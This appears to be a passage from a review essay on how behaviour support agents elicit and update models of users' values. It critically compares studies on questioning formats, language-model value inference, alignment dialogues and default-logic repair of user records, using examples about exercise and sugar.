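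The students also disagree about how best to ask. Kastelein compared the five interfaces and reported the fewest corrections, 0.8 per person, for a written interface with comparative questions. But Vizuroiu (2023), who studied that interface in *Accuracy of textual interfaces using comparative questions to elicit personal value-related information*, concluded that comparative questions worked less well than isolated ones. The 0.8 can't be right as an average per person, because the four student researchers alone made 27 corrections on that interface, or 1.8 for each of the 15 participants. Perhaps some students averaged over scenarios and others over people. Vizuroiu also found that accuracy fell as context affected more of the values. That finding is more useful, because context is the part of the model that grows fastest.

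### What language models change

In 2020, Moonen and Tielman wrote that many automated systems couldn't hold a conversation about values. That is no longer true. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from 2025. Over one to seven weeks, participants sent an average of 159 messages about their work, friends, food and games, in several languages. Rigid software caused much of what went wrong at the two lowest levels in Berka's studies. A current language model can easily handle "all of them" or an answer that begins "well maybe".

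Berka and colleagues expected misunderstandings about structure and concepts to be more persistent, because they come from the user model itself. A language model could avoid many of them by letting people talk normally and filling in the tree without showing it to them. Chen's prototype does something similar, turning users' answers into structured entries in a user model during the conversation. But users who never see the structure don't learn what the agent is recording, and helping them learn this was one of the main reasons for asking them.

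Yun and colleagues went further and had the model infer people's values from the chats without asking about them. The model predicted each participant's answers to a 57-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. Its predictions matched the participants' own answers moderately well, but it overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. When participants compared two charts of their values without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own answers. Yet 13 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values, which is a reason not to rely on users' impressions when judging whether an agent has understood them. The participants were all in their twenties and came from the researchers' networks, and newer models may do better.

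Better scores of this kind still wouldn't be enough for Tielman's calculation. They describe how important security or tradition is to someone in general, but the agent needs to know how carrying an umbrella when it rains affects John's health. A language model could plausibly draft such numbers from ordinary conversation, including numbers for context factors that John would never think to list. The agent could then ask him only about the numbers where a different answer would change a norm, much as the program in the ultimatum game needed only about two well-chosen questions. None of these researchers has tried this yet.

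## Finding out why a user did not follow the advice

Even a user model that starts out accurate will sometimes produce advice that the user ignores. *Why don't you do what you said you would?* (Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Anna, who tells her support agent that she wants to eat less sugar. The agent adjusts the options in her online grocery shop, but one day she puts sweets in her basket anyway. They may be for her birthday party, in which case the agent's record of her is incomplete because it doesn't include the party. She may also simply have fancied something sweet, and then the record may be fine. The agent can't tell which from her basket, so it has to ask her.

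In Tielman's framework, the missing entry would be a context factor. Suppose buying sweets scores −3 for health. A birthday factor of +3 for friendship would bring the value sum to zero, and on Anna's birthday a permission would override her general prohibition under the specificity rule.

Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023), in *Acquiring Semantic Knowledge for User Model Updates via Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, use "misalignment" for support that doesn't match what the user needs or wants. In an alignment dialogue, the agent and the user try to achieve or maintain a match. They may first have to establish whether anything is wrong, because a skipped run doesn't prove that the advice to run was bad. If something is wrong, the agent may have reasoned badly from a correct record of the user, or the record may have been wrong from the start. The user's surroundings, mood, health or goals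 may also have changed since the record was made.

### Alignment with one person

In AI research, "alignment" usually means, more broadly, making AI systems act in line with human values so that they don't endanger people or society. That raises the question of whose values should count. In *AI Alignment Dialogues*, Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2022) cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that the main task is to find fair ways of choosing the values. They set this question aside because their agent serves one user, and they treat what the user tells the agent as the main source of information about the user's values.

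This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Gabriel also distinguishes between aligning an AI system with someone's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, which can conflict within one person. Anna's instruction was to help her avoid sugar, but her behaviour in the shop suggests a preference for sweets.

An agent can also fit its user well and still do harm. In the thesis, Chen describes a user who wants help exercising to a dangerous degree, or skipping medication against medical advice. The agent could refuse, gently steer the user towards something else or bring in a human expert, but it would first have to recognise the danger. Tielman's norms come only from the user's values, so they provide no independent limit.

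Chen and colleagues argue that open conversation also reduces the risk of manipulation, because the agent discusses the user's decision directly instead of influencing it unnoticed. That seems right about hidden influence, but an agent that knows exactly why someone skips the gym is also better able to talk them out of their reasons.

### How people react to the questions

For the 2023 study, Chen and colleagues held two online focus groups with 13 adults in total, whose average age was 26. Participants read written conversations between a support agent and a 55-year-old salesman with high blood pressure, who is also called John, and imagined themselves in his place. There were six scenarios:

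- It is raining, and John doesn't want to go running.
- He is too tired to exercise after work.
- He wants pizza, cake and beer at his birthday party.
- He finds his exercise schedule too repetitive.
- He has been cycling to work as the agent advised, but for the sake of the environment and not his health, and now he prefers the bus.
- He doesn't feel like going to the gym, and the agent keeps insisting.

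The conversations differed in how deeply the agent questioned John, how it reacted when he refused, and who spoke first. In one version of the rain scenario, the agent accepts the rain as a reason and suggests exercising at home. In the other, it keeps asking until John says getting wet is uncomfortable, then asks whether comfort is more important than his health. Most participants disliked this probing, even if they understood its purpose, and one said the second version "just gives me guilt".

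The main finding was that the agent's wording could affect how users felt about themselves and about the agent. When the agent called the party food unhealthy, one participant found it judgemental. Reminding John that he had set the goal himself came across as annoying. Participants also found it sarcastic or passive-aggressive when the agent acknowledged his values by mentioning that enjoyment was important to him too. They preferred an agent that suggested an alternative to one that just accepted the refusal.

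Participants also found it weird when the agent asked whether a refusal was a one-time thing. This is a problem for the designers, because the agent would use the answer to decide whether to change its record. But the study can't show how common or how strong such reactions would be among real users, because its participants were 13 young adults reading about a man twice their age. Chen and colleagues present the study as a first step and call for more studies in which people take part in the conversation themselves.

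### Three ways of asking

The 2025 experiment did this with 234 people from Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Most were young, with 83% under 35. Each participant gave a chatbot one health goal and three situations in which it might be hard to keep to it. The chatbot then discussed one of these situations, chosen at random, in one of three ways:

- With repeated "why" questions, it asked which factors influenced the person's choice, why that was important, what feeling it gave them, and why. This format borrows from laddering, an interview technique that works from the features of a situation through their consequences to the person's values.
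- With open questions on set topics, it asked about the social side of the situation, then its context, then the person's values.
- With multiple choice, it asked about the same topics but offered lists of answers, including nine values such as security and self-respect.

The chatbot then summarised the reasons. Participants rated how accurate and complete the summary was, how they felt, and how satisfied they were with the conversation. The averages were as follows:

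| Rating | Repeated "why" | Set topics | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shame (1–5) | 2.66 | 2.45 | 2.42 |
| Guilt (1–5) | 3.02 | 2.95 | 2.74 |
| Authentic pride (1–5) | 2.57 | 2.89 | 2.90 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.13 | 4.37 | 4.41 |
| Accuracy (1–5) | 4.03 | 4.06 | 3.96 |
| Completeness (1–5) | 4.12 | 4.17 | 3.78 |

Chen and colleagues predicted that the "why" questions would cause the most self-conscious emotion, such as shame and guilt, but the results did not support this. The only significant predictor of either feeling was how prone to shame the person was, as measured by a questionnaire beforehand. The two coefficients are 0.43 and 0.46, though the paper's text and table differ on which is for shame and which is for guilt.

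The averages for shame and guilt do differ in the predicted direction, and groups of about 78 people are too small to rule out a modest effect. The situations were also ones participants expected to find hard, rather than lapses the agent had just detected. Chen acknowledges that feelings may be stronger in real life.

The "why" questions lowered authentic pride, the kind that comes from a sense of accomplishment, by 0.28 points compared with open questions on set topics. Chen and colleagues suggest that "why" can sound like a demand for justification. This is plausible and fits what the focus groups disliked. But the "why" format also had an extra question and covered people's feelings, so the experiment can't show that the word itself caused the drop.

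They also predicted lower satisfaction after the "why" questions. The regression gives a drop of 0.41 points compared with set topics, but this figure applies only to people with a university degree, because the model estimates a separate effect for people whose education ended with high school. Graduates' satisfaction averaged 4.02 after "why" questions and 4.42 after set topics. Among the others, it was slightly higher after "why" questions, at 4.43 against 4.25, but this reversal is weak evidence because only 17 of them answered those questions.

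Multiple choice was expected to produce less accurate and less complete reasons. Completeness was 0.41 points lower than with set topics, but accuracy didn't differ significantly. The paper's conclusion attributes the loss of completeness to the "why" questions, which contradicts its own results. Multiple choice always gives the agent an answer to store, even when that answer explains nothing. For example, one participant, whose goal was to go to the gym, described being ill and then chose "contact frequency" as a social reason for not going.

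The last prediction was that multiple-choice questions would reveal the most about values, social aspects and context, and "why" questions the least. Chen and colleagues counted how many answers to the open questions contained new information, and how many of those revealed a value. When the agent asked directly about values, 30% of the answers with new information revealed one, compared with an average of 15% for the "why" questions. They conclude that specific questions are better at getting specific information.

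For values, this conclusion is doubtful, because the percentages leave out everyone who added nothing new. Only 51% of people gave new information when asked about their values, so about 15 of every 100 people asked revealed a new value. The question "Why is it important to you?" produced nearly as many, 14 in 100, and the four questions in the "why" format together produced about 27 mentions of values per 100 people. The 15 for set topics may be slightly low, since it covers only the question about values. Set topics had a clear advantage for social aspects, with about 39 mentions per 100 people compared with 8 for the "why" format. There is no comparable count for multiple choice, so the prediction that it would rank first remains untested.

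The "why" format also confused some users. About 15% of the answers explained why the person had set the goal rather than why they might fail to keep to it. Because the chatbot followed a fixed script, it couldn't correct this misunderstanding the way a current language model could.

### From an answer to an entry in the record

In the thesis, defended in March 2026, Chen recommends combining the formats, so that users can write their own answer or ask for suggestions. Chen also treats participants' answers as evidence of what a user model should contain. Besides values, social aspects and context, participants mentioned lasting personal and environmental constraints, preferences, obligations, beliefs, and the practical and emotional consequences of their choices.

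Chen and colleagues suggest collecting the lasting constraints when the user first sets up the agent, and storing preferences and obligations as norms. Storing them this way fits poorly with Tielman's framework. If Anna enters an obligation directly, the agent has no value numbers for it and can't recalculate it when her circumstances change.

They also found that people often went on to mention values after talking about social aspects, obligations or context, so the researchers recommend starting with obstacles and leaving values until last. The numbers are small, with only about four people mentioning a social aspect in their first answer to the "why" questions. But diabetes experts whom Chen interviewed described a similar order in their consultations, which hardly touch on values and emotions unless the patient fails to change. An agent could likewise ask about values and emotions only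 when the user keeps ignoring the advice.

Turning an explanation into structured entries can also lose information. Chen asked people to act as a lifestyle coach and read about a user's reasons for not keeping to a goal. Some read the original conversation, some a structured list, and some an interactive diagram. Those with the conversation answered questions about its content most accurately, while those with the list were faster. No format was consistently best for questions that required reasoning beyond what the user had said. Of the people who had the list, 62.5% would have preferred the conversation, often for its full context.

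Chen's prototype combines the user's answers with medical knowledge about type 2 diabetes. If more exercise is medically advisable, the program can use the person's preferences to choose between a gym visit and a walk with family. This shows that the parts can work together, but Chen reports no trial with patients. The thesis also leaves open how an agent can tell when it has asked enough questions.

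### Locating the faulty assumption

Even a clear answer doesn't always show which part of its record the agent should change. *Using Default Logic to Create Adaptable User Models for Behavior Support Agents* (Wolff, De Boer and colleagues, including Van Riemsdijk, 2024) approaches this problem with default logic, a formal way of reasoning with assumptions that normally hold but can have exceptions. A follow-up by Wolff, De Boer and colleagues, *Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents*, adds a dialogue for finding the part that needs changing.

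The agent starts with a set of facts, *K*, that it treats as certain, and a set of default rules, *D*. Each rule has a condition φ and a conclusion ψ:

If φ holds, and nothing contradicts ψ, assume ψ.

Suppose *K* contains the facts that it isn't raining and that the user wants only one workout a day. One rule is to suggest a run if it isn't raining. Another is to suggest the rowing machine unless there is a reason against it. The agent can't apply both, because that would make two workouts, so it has two possible sets of conclusions, called extensions. The user prefers running to rowing, so the agent recommends a run.

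The user replies that they don't want to run because it's raining. The agent may have missed the rain, or it may have the user's preferences wrong. To find out, it states the goal, the action and the context behind its advice, and asks which of them is mistaken. The next step depends on the answer:

- If the user picks "it isn't raining", the agent shows the stored facts that led to this conclusion, and the user removes the wrong one. The rule for running then no longer applies.
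- If the user picks the run and would rather row, the agent finds rowing in the extension it rejected. It shows the preference that put running first, and the user can change it.
- If the user would rather swim and no rule mentions swimming, the agent asks when it should suggest swimming and how it compares with the other options.

If a rule for the alternative exists but something blocks it, the agent shows the user the obstacle and continues the search from there. This way, the user has to judge only a small piece of the reasoning at a time.

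This would help with a weakness in Tielman's framework, where the agent can't tell from a corrected norm which number was wrong. John's agent could show him the −1 for his back and the +3 for rain, and ask which looks wrong. The two models differ, though, because in default logic as Wolff and colleagues use it here, the agent stores the user's ranking of running and rowing but not the effects on health or comfort that might explain it. Wolff and colleagues haven't yet tested the dialogue with users. They also leave for later how to protect facts that users shouldn't be able to change for safety reasons, and how to distinguish permanent changes from temporary exceptions.

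### A wrong norm, a new situation or temptation

Anna's purchase of sweets could also be a temporary exception, and the right response depends on why she bought them. If she no longer cares about cutting down on sugar, her norm is wrong and the agent should change the numbers behind it. If the sweets are for her birthday, the agent should only add a context factor. If she gave in to temptation, the norm is still right and she may need more support. Changing the norm in that case would end the agent's help when she needs it, but if she has given up the goal and the norm stays the same, the agent will keep reminding her about it.

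None of these studies tested whether an agent can tell the explanations apart. In the 2025 experiment, participants chose the goal themselves and then named situations that would make it hard to stick to, so the design assumed the goal was right. Chen and colleagues sorted the answers by topic, not by whether the agent should change its record. The accuracy ratings measure whether people recognised their reasons in the summary, but people who give in to temptation can sincerely blame tiredness or a busy day. Some participants cited only a lack of energy, time or motivation, which could fit any of the three explanations.

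The definition of misalignment covers support that fails to match what the user "needs or wants", so it also leaves open what the agent should do when the two conflict. Anna wants the sweets when she is in front of them, but her own goal requires her to leave them. Chen and colleagues recognise this as a moral problem and concentrate on how users want to discuss it. Letting Anna decide respects her autonomy, but if the agent asks while she is shopping, she has to decide when the temptation is strongest.

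However, the agent can't simply side with the original goal. Chen points out that people may have good reasons to reject a goal like losing weight, such as finding it psychologically harmful. Their resistance then shows that the goal doesn't suit them, and more encouragement would make the support worse.

The dialogue designed by Wolff and colleagues is particularly ill-suited to temptation, because it ends only when the agent has changed its record. Anna cannot say that the advice was right and she bought the sweets anyway. If the agent used this dialogue after every lapse, its record would gradually come to match what she does, which asking her was meant to prevent.

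A more direct approach would be to ask Anna whether she wants the same advice next time. "Yes" would suggest that she gave in to temptation, "not on my birthday" that a context factor is missing, and "no" that the norm is wrong. The focus groups found a similar question about a one-time thing weird, but they read it in the middle of a conversation about John's refusal. Anna might find the question less odd a day later, when she isn't looking at sweets. Her answer could still be mistaken, so a record of her behaviour would be useful. If she says "not on my birthday" but buys sweets every week, the birthday is probably not the reason.
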